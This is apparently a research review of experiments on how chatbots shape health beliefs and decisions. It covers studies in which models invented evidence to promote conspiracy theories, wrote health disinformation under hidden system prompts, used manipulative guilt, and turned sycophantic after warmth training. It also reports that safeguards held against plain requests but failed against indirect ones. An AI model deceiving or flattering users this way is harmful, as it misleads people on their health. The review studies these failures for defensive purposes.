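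These correlations do not show that guilt backfires. A chatbot may use guilt because the person is already resisting, just as the chatbots in the HPV trial probably offered more sympathy to parents who were reluctant. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so some may be due to chance. Ordinary arguments, which both chatbots could use, may also have done most of the persuading. That would fit Hackenburg's finding that information matters more than technique.

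In the health task, the instruction to manipulate led to more flips, but nobody counted the manipulative cues. The extra flips could have come from guilt, fear or false promises, or from a livelier conversation, since people rated the manipulative chatbot as more knowledgeable than the goal-only one (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5). A health service therefore can't judge how persuasive a chatbot is by counting its manipulative cues, although the count still helps to show whether the chatbot treats people fairly.

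### Chatbots that argue for a false belief

Gemini was told to promote one of two reasonable options, whereas *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could make people believe something untrue. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, so the results don't apply to firm believers or firm sceptics. These were not health trials, but a parent who has heard a rumour about a vaccine and is unsure whether to believe it is in a somewhat similar position.

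Each person talked with a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, the model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and got similar results, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

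Arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's belief by a large amount than arguing for it. In the first experiment, belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading chatbot more often produced a small increase in belief.

People also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. General trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the misleading chatbot, and by 0.37 among those who talked to the version that argued against the theory. The researchers suggest that this may be because the misleading chatbot agreed with something its users already half believed, while the other had to contradict them.

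### Correcting the damage

Before participants left, the researchers told them that the AI had probably given them false information, and a new chatbot then rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant was initially unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after they talked with the misleading chatbot, then fell to 10 after the correction.

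This was close to an ideal correction. It came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the correcting model had a full record of what the first model wrote. People misled by a real chatbot may not find out for months, if ever. The result is more relevant to a health agency that discovers its own chatbot has been giving wrong advice. An agency that has kept the conversations and can contact the users could send each of them a specific correction.

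### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence from GPT-4o's prompt and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The chatbot that argued against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from its effect without the instruction. The share of false claims made in support of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

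The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before, presumably because it had fewer arguments it could use.

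The chatbot could still mislead people with true statements. In a hypothetical health example, a chatbot accurately lists girls who fell ill in the month after an HPV vaccination but leaves out that unvaccinated girls of the same age fall ill about as often. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 10.7 and 11.5 points.

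The evidence for the accuracy instruction is limited because the researchers compared separate experiments, with separately recruited participants, rather than randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without it. Participants in the third experiment were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. Age had no reliable association with how easily people changed their minds, so the age gap probably doesn't explain such a large drop. In practice, the instruction only helps if the person who writes the prompt includes it. It could keep a health service's own chatbot from giving inaccurate information, but someone who wants to deceive people will leave it out.

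### Newer models

Whether a model follows a harmful prompt also depends on how its developer trained it. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with one of four newer models, each with its normal safeguards and a prompt that allowed it to invent evidence. The table compares results from all four experiments when the model was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Instruction about truth | Change in belief | Share of supporting claims that were false |
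|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | May invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | May invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | May invent evidence | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which reduced people's belief in it. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and people's belief rose by more than it had with GPT-4o. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such a prompt, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so.

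Models that made a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Claude had the lowest share of false claims and the largest effect on belief, while Gemini had the highest share and the smallest effect. The differences between the models are partly chance and could have many causes, but they fit Hackenburg's political experiments, where false claims did not increase persuasion once the amount of information was accounted for.

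Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. After hearing arguments against their theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing arguments in favour, the proportion rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant, and barely changed with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share publicly because spreading false information can damage their reputation. This caution may limit how far a health rumour spreads, but people who believe the rumour may still decide to skip a vaccination.

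Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start changed their minds more in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

### Chatbots that give false health answers

No comparable experiment has exposed people to dangerous health advice, because testing whether they follow it would be unethical. Researchers have instead asked models for false health information and checked the answers. These tests show what a model will write, but they don't measure whether people would believe it.

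Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hidden instructions to answer health questions incorrectly. The questions included whether sunscreen causes skin cancer (Cyprus Mail, *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, 2025). The models complied consistently and used scientific language and invented references to make their answers look credible (RT Magazine, *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*). The team also tested some publicly available chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, which gave false information 97% of the time. Some models partly resisted, which suggests that better safeguards are technically possible (University of South Australia statement, 2025).

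Users can hardly detect this kind of misuse, because a chatbot that lies about sunscreen can look exactly like one a clinic set up in good faith.

Members of the same team later tested whether ordinary users could get false health information from popular consumer chatbots. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent each of six chatbots 90 requests in November 2025 for material supporting false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5) never produced any. Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI each did so for 60% to 73% of the requests. Gemini refused every plainly worded request but complied with nearly all the less direct ones, so it would have appeared completely safe in a test that used only plain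 requests.

Safeguards improved in some chatbots but weakened in another. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both wrote disinformation in response to plain requests in 2023 but no longer did so in 2025. Microsoft's Copilot refused all such requests in 2023 but complied with almost half in 2025. Copilot ran on GPT-5, which is closely related to the model in ChatGPT, so the protection evidently depends on the whole product and not just on the company that made the model.

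A health organisation that builds its own chatbot can't assume that a model will be as cautious under the organisation's system prompt as it is in the developer's app. Claude refused every request in its consumer app, but in the conspiracy experiments a newer Claude model promoted the theory in 97% of conversations when the researchers wrote the system prompt. The models, subjects and prompts were all different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

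*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that two older models still in use, V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. The most resistant model in the comparison, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, refused only 15 of 50 requests. The researchers were simulating deliberate misuse rather than doctors' normal use, but they are concerned because many Chinese hospitals have built DeepSeek into their clinical work. They recommend that staff check everything it writes before using it with patients.

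## Experiments on warmth, human-like style and trust

A friendly or human-like manner can make people trust a chatbot more even when it gives false health advice. Training a model to sound warm also tends to make it less accurate. When people know who is giving the advice, they find a nurse more credible than an AI, but whether the advice sounds right to them matters about as much.

The experiments vary different qualities of a chatbot. A chatty style includes small talk and signs of typing, warmth is friendliness that suggests good intentions, and empathy is a response to someone's feelings. A chatbot can be chatty without showing empathy, so a result about one quality doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

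### False health claims from a chatty assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people trust a chatbot that is wrong. They asked 477 American adults to try out a new AI health assistant called Aida. Participants believed it ran on ChatGPT's technology, but the researchers had prepared its replies in advance, with false claims in them. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news story, that one false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

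Participants got one of two versions of Aida. The chatty one greeted them, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The plain one did none of this. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper article about the study, reports that the false claims stayed on screen for about eight seconds. With so little time to think, participants may have relied more on first impressions than someone rereading advice at home would.

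People trusted the chatty Aida more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people's general assumptions about machines. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, distinguish a positive assumption, that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a human, from a negative one, that it lacks human judgement. The chatty style weakened the negative assumption. Participants saw Aida as less cold and mechanical, and this was associated with more trust in its answers, including the false ones. They did not see Aida as more accurate or objective, so it seems to have gained trust only by being less robotic.

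This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers assigned the style at random, but they could only measure people's assumptions about machines, and they did so after the conversation, along with trust. Someone who liked Aida for another reason may then have described it as less mechanical. The chatty version also combined several features, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Remembering what a user typed earlier, for example, may make an assistant seem attentive in a way that small talk doesn't.

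The researchers also varied whether people could check Aida's claims. One group had no way to check. A second saw a cue about checking but could not act on it (McVerry describes a small warning icon, Век a button that didn't work). A third had to press a button to check before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to press it. The cue alone changed trust very little. People who actually checked found the information much less credible, and this went with lower trust in Aida. Checking worked mainly by making Aida seem less accurate, an impression the chatty style had not affected. This suggests that people can find an assistant pleasantly human and still doubt what it writes.

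Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. They only had to press a button, so fewer might check if they had to look up the answer themselves. But people asking about their own illness might be more careful than people testing a product. Those who chose to check may also have been more suspicious from the start. The compulsory group is more informative on this point because nobody in it could opt out.

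People could check only Aida's false claims, so the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them suspicious of whatever they check.

### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice general knowledge questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong, and the chatbot's tone was either warm or neutral throughout. People could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

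When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers think the warm tone may have made people less certain and so more willing to agree with its answer.

Being able to look things up did not solve the problem, because people did not focus on the answers that needed checking. Whether they checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. People who consulted a second AI tended to get more answers right, but those who used ordinary web search did not. These are correlations, so the second AI may not have caused the higher scores. Participants earned just 10p for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to check carefully.

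Warmth does not always make people more compliant. In the same team's experiment on flood defences, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, but it was arguing against expert advice. The chatbot in the newer experiment only had to answer a question that most people couldn't answer themselves.

A human-like tone also made no difference in an experiment reported in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief with an AI. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and made the tone more conversational in half the cases. Belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and about 6 for the other ideas, regardless of the label or tone.

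The results may differ from those for Aida because the AI in the conspiracy experiment gave more argument. It responded to people's own beliefs with detailed reasons, which they could judge on their merits. Aida's false claims appeared for only a few seconds, and participants had little to judge them by except their impression of Aida. If this is right, style would matter most when a chatbot gives a short, confident answer on an unfamiliar subject, as it often does in health. No experiment has tested this directly.

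### Models trained to be warm

The Aida experiment varied only the style and kept the content the same, but in practice, changing a model's style can also change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much the answers change in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a paper in *Nature*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

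The researchers then asked the original and warm versions of each model 1,625 questions about medical knowledge, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four kinds of question.

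The team's web summary of the study gives the example of the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and start to explain how it could help.

The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from the warm models (percentage points) |
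|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last row is the most worrying for health, because a parent frightened by a vaccine rumour will probably mention both the fear and the rumour. The original models also made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, but warmth training made this form of sycophancy worse.

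Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the habit from people. People who are being warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others, so a model trained to imitate warmth may learn to do the same. Their checks support the idea that warmth itself was responsible. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in error rates.

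Standard tests could easily miss the extra errors that warm models make. On tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, all the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A health service that tested a warm chatbot only with plainly worded questions would find some of the extra errors but miss those that appear when a user is sad or already believes something false.

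The results don't show that every warm chatbot is inaccurate. The researchers trained for warmth alone, while a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. Newer models may also be better at combining the two. In the bowel cancer trial, for example, clinicians found no errors in a sample of the AI messages, even though the chatbot was instructed to use a supportive counselling style. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that the same trade-off can appear when a model is only instructed to be warmer, so a health service can't assume that it will avoid the problem by skipping the warmth training.

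### Deserved trust or lowered vigilance?

Empathetic health chatbots could give better advice, because a patient who feels understood may describe symptoms more fully. The extra trust would then be deserved. But sympathy may also make people less watchful, so that they accept good and bad advice alike. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026) describes the same conflict, in which empathetic expressions may improve a consultation but also help misinformation spread.

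So far, the evidence better fits the second view, that a human-like style seems to add trust whatever the content. The style helped Aida even though trust was not deserved there. Ho, Wijaya and Ou (2025), in *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction*, found that human-like cues also increased people's trust in a chatbot that corrected scientific misinformation, and made them more willing to share the corrections. Such a style would therefore be as useful to someone selling a fake cure as to a health agency with accurate information.

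Other experiments had similar results. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose most among the people their chatbot had misled.

However, an empathetic chatbot had little chance to earn trust in these experiments. Aida's replies were fixed, so nothing participants disclosed could have improved its advice. A fairer test would let people describe a real problem to a warm or a neutral chatbot, then compare the quality of the advice and how often people rejected the chatbot's mistakes.

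A chatbot also may not have to seem human for people to open up to it, since some men in the Hong Kong trial of HIV self-testing may have preferred the chatbot because it was not a person.

According to Век, Liao and Sundar see no harm in a friendly style when an AI assistant writes a poem or a joke, but think it can work against people who need accurate health advice.

### Nurses, "AI nurses" and ChatGPT

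People trust AI less than clinicians when they know which one the advice comes from. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The researchers told each participant, at random, that the advice came from a licensed nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the person should follow it.

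Participants found advice from the human nurse more credible than advice from either AI. The researchers had removed anyone who could not correctly name the source, so this result applies to people who noticed the label. The label may make less difference to people who skim.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. In one scenario, a person wanted to lower their cholesterol. Some participants read the expected advice to cut saturated fat, while others read the surprising advice that full-fat dairy was fine if the person ate fewer carbohydrates. In another, a person had chest discomfort, and the expected advice was to go to the emergency room at once. The surprising advice was to treat it as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers considered the surprising advice accurate in both cases, but participants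 found it less credible, especially for chest pain.

For chest pain, this may have been sensible caution, because an unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes time and money, but ignoring a heart attack can be fatal. As a general habit, though, trusting whatever sounds right would lead people to trust a sycophantic chatbot that repeats what they already think, and to trust an accurate one less when it corrects a popular myth.

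A third scenario, about whether a woman should freeze her eggs, tested whether people would judge politically slanted advice differently when it came from a nurse than when it came from an AI. Some participants read advice stressing starting a family and conceiving naturally, and others read advice stressing a woman's independence. The slant changed how biased the advice seemed to participants, but this effect did not differ significantly between the nurse and the AIs.

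People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. In this study, scepticism meant distrust of medical institutions combined with confidence in managing one's own health. Earlier research links that attitude to delayed doctor's visits and less preventive care, so a chatbot might reach people who avoid clinics. There was a hint of a similar pattern in the bowel cancer trial among people with less trust in the CDC. The risk is that people who distrust medicine may also be less likely to check a chatbot's advice with a clinician.

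Participants in Landrum's experiment judged advice given to someone else and had nothing at stake themselves. Their ratings don't show whether they would wait a week to see a nurse when a chatbot could answer immediately.

### When an AI disagrees with the doctor

AI can also affect how much patients trust their doctors. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to act as a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

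Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. The increase in uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans. An AI that disagrees with a doctor could therefore damage a patient's trust even when the doctor is right. The experiment did not include a second opinion from a human colleague, which might also have unsettled people.

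Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. More than half of participants did, but the researchers did not randomly assign this perception, so those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. A patient who has known a real doctor for years might also react differently to a disagreement than someone who has just met a chatbot.

The researchers suggest that doctors explain why an AI might disagree. For example, its data may come mostly from white Western patients, so its conclusion may not apply to the person in the room. They expect this explanation to make the doctor seem more diligent and the diagnosis seem less uncertain, but they did not test this in the experiment.

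## Experiments on whether people decide better or worse with chatbot advice

Trust ratings don't measure whether people make better decisions after consulting a chatbot. In a 2024 experiment by Oxford researchers, members of the public who used an LLM chose the right health service about as often as people who used a search engine or any other source they liked, but they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Medical students got more than twice as many diagnoses right with an LLM as without one. Few experiments have yet tested how the public makes decisions with newer models.

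### Wrong advice followed and good advice ignored

A test of reliance needs wrong advice to detect overreliance and correct advice to detect underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A person who follows all of a chatbot's advice doesn't meet this definition, even if the chatbot is nearly always right.

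People may also agree with a chatbot because they had already reached the same answer. One method in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore uses only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts how often the person switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

In an invented example, a health chatbot gives a wrong answer in 10% of consultations, and people act on 60% of its wrong answers. The share of consultations that end in a wrong action is then

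0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%.

The table shows how this changes with the chatbot's accuracy and people's trust in it.

| Change | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that people follow | Consultations that end in a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Trust rises | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Accuracy improves | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Accuracy improves and trust rises | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
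| Accuracy improves slightly and trust rises | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |

In the last row, the chatbot is more accurate than at the start but leads to more wrong actions, because people question it less. An error rate of 10% may be too low. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports nearly 76% accuracy on everyday health questions. At that accuracy, if people followed 60% of the wrong answers, about 14% of consultations would end in a wrong action.

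This calculation leaves out people who ignore good advice. If 90 of every 100 people get a correct answer and a fifth of them ignore it, that is 18 people, compared with the six who act on a wrong answer. More trust could therefore do more good than harm, depending on what those 18 people do instead.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Participants rejected about 28% of the AI's correct advice and followed about 61% of its wrong advice. They were right in about 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the AI. Changing how the advice was displayed didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong. With one display, people followed correct advice more often than with another (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%).

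*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the more serious error for India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training and her supervisor, but accepting a wrong answer may lead her to give the wrong dose. This argument is weaker for someone at home with a sudden headache and a stiff neck, who may have nobody to ask and could die if they ignore correct advice to call an ambulance. Yazan and colleagues note that researchers have studied underreliance much less, although it can be just as harmful.

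### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke that causes a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

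Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to talk with an LLM at least once per scenario. The models were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group was a strong comparison because its members used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

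The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
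| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were much worse at naming relevant conditions than the models alone, and also worse than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If about a third of LLM users named one, roughly 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the most serious possibilities. The paper's abstract understates this result by describing the LLM users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks.

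Choosing the right place to get care usually matters more for a patient than naming the illness, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose correctly. Only 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

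The advice itself was part of the problem. A participant who always got GPT-4o's best answer and followed it would still have chosen the wrong level of care in about 35% of cases.

### Where the conversations failed

The models did not give some of the information they could have given because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those 16 the person never mentioned any further symptoms. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

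Participants also often failed to use the model's correct suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants then named one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Participants apparently couldn't tell which suggestions to take seriously, so they dropped some correct ones and kept some wrong ones.

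The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the person gave more detail. In another, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues call the messages very similar and treat the case as a sign that the model is inconsistent. But StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that the person who got the right advice had stressed how suddenly the headache began, while the other didn't mention it. A doctor would probably have asked about this, since patients can't be expected to know that it matters.

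*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the large gap between the models' and users' performance in the trial to people's difficulty in supplying context, and explores chatbots that ask for it. The trial's figures suggest that asking for context would solve only part of the problem. Even if the models had done as well in every conversation as they did alone, people would still have had to pick the right condition from a list.

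Tests without real users didn't predict these failures. When GPT-4o played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Some models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. A newer model with better exam scores won't necessarily help the public more, although Bean and colleagues acknowledge that it might.

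### Where users did better

A symptom-checking app did improve the public's decisions in one study. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a January 2025 paper, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked people where they would seek care before and after using either an app or an LLM. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app, which the researchers describe as high-performing, but was 54.8% before and 54.2% after using the LLM. Symptom-checking apps typically ask a fixed series of questions and end with one recommendation, so users don't have to know which details matter or choose among several recommendations. This may explain the app's advantage, but its advice may also have been better.

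The clearest benefit from an LLM was among medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students who diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The adjusted odds ratio was 7.0 (confidence interval 3.8 to 14.4), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

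Much of this advantage came from one hard case, a rare disease of the blood vessels called granulomatosis with polyangiitis. Of the students with an LLM, 85.3% diagnosed it correctly, while none of the others did. The totals imply that there were three cases, and that the LLM group still did much better on the other two, getting about 74% right compared with about 49% for the comparison group.

The difficulty of the cases could help explain why the students benefited and the Oxford participants didn't. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms people might already recognise, and they note that results might differ for rarer ones. An LLM can help more when the user wouldn't otherwise recognise the condition. But the students' training also helped them describe a case and judge the model's suggestions, so a member of the public with the same rare disease might not benefit as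 much.

Experienced doctors can benefit too, though they also follow wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from an LLM. The researchers didn't tell them that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate overall, but the model's errors also misled them. Both can happen when most of the advice is right. The net gain depends on how many errors the researchers include, so it doesn't directly predict the gain in a clinic. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which physicians with an LLM did only marginally better than those without, and worse than the LLM alone.

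A completed Chinese trial should allow a closer comparison with the Oxford results. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes a trial in which members of the public used either an LLM or a search engine to assess common illnesses. According to the summary on Syfrah, the LLM was DeepSeek. Participants first guessed without help, so the results should show whether the advice improved their answers or made them worse.

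### Can people recognise wrong medical answers?

The Oxford participants had to judge several suggestions at once. Other studies have shown people a single answer and asked whether they would follow it. For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. GPT-3 is the oldest model in any of these experiments. Four physicians rated its answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy.

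The preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes three experiments with about 100 people each. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except for validity.

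| Answer written by | Rated valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice | Would seek medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.42 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers on every measure. They also said they were about as willing to follow the AI answers, and the differences in willingness were not statistically significant.

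But some of the "low accuracy" answers that participants supposedly overtrusted may have been reasonable. An answer got this label even if three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes" when asked whether it was accurate. The physicians who set the labels also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers as about equally accurate. The doctors' answers were also a poor standard of comparison, because they were short forum replies that participants found harder to understand.

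Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that most people did not judge wrong chatbot advice to be accurate. They asked 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. Five of the answers were wrong. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each wrong answer to be accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for the correct ones. Participants also trusted the wrong answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

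The errors in this study were probably easier to spot. One answer told a person with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", and only 11% accepted that. More people (36%) accepted the more reasonable-sounding claim that a headache with disturbed vision was probably just eye strain or dehydration. The researchers decided which answers were wrong without a clinician's review. They also showed everyone the answers in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious as they went along.

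Participants didn't always believe correct advice either. Thirty percent judged one correct answer, about a child with a high fever, to be inaccurate. If parents reacted the same way to a real chatbot, a substantial minority would reject good advice.

### Repeated errors and the loss of "I don't know"

People can learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes only if they find out about the mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. When the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation, they learned how much to trust the adviser. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in conversations where the person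 was already confident of the true answer.

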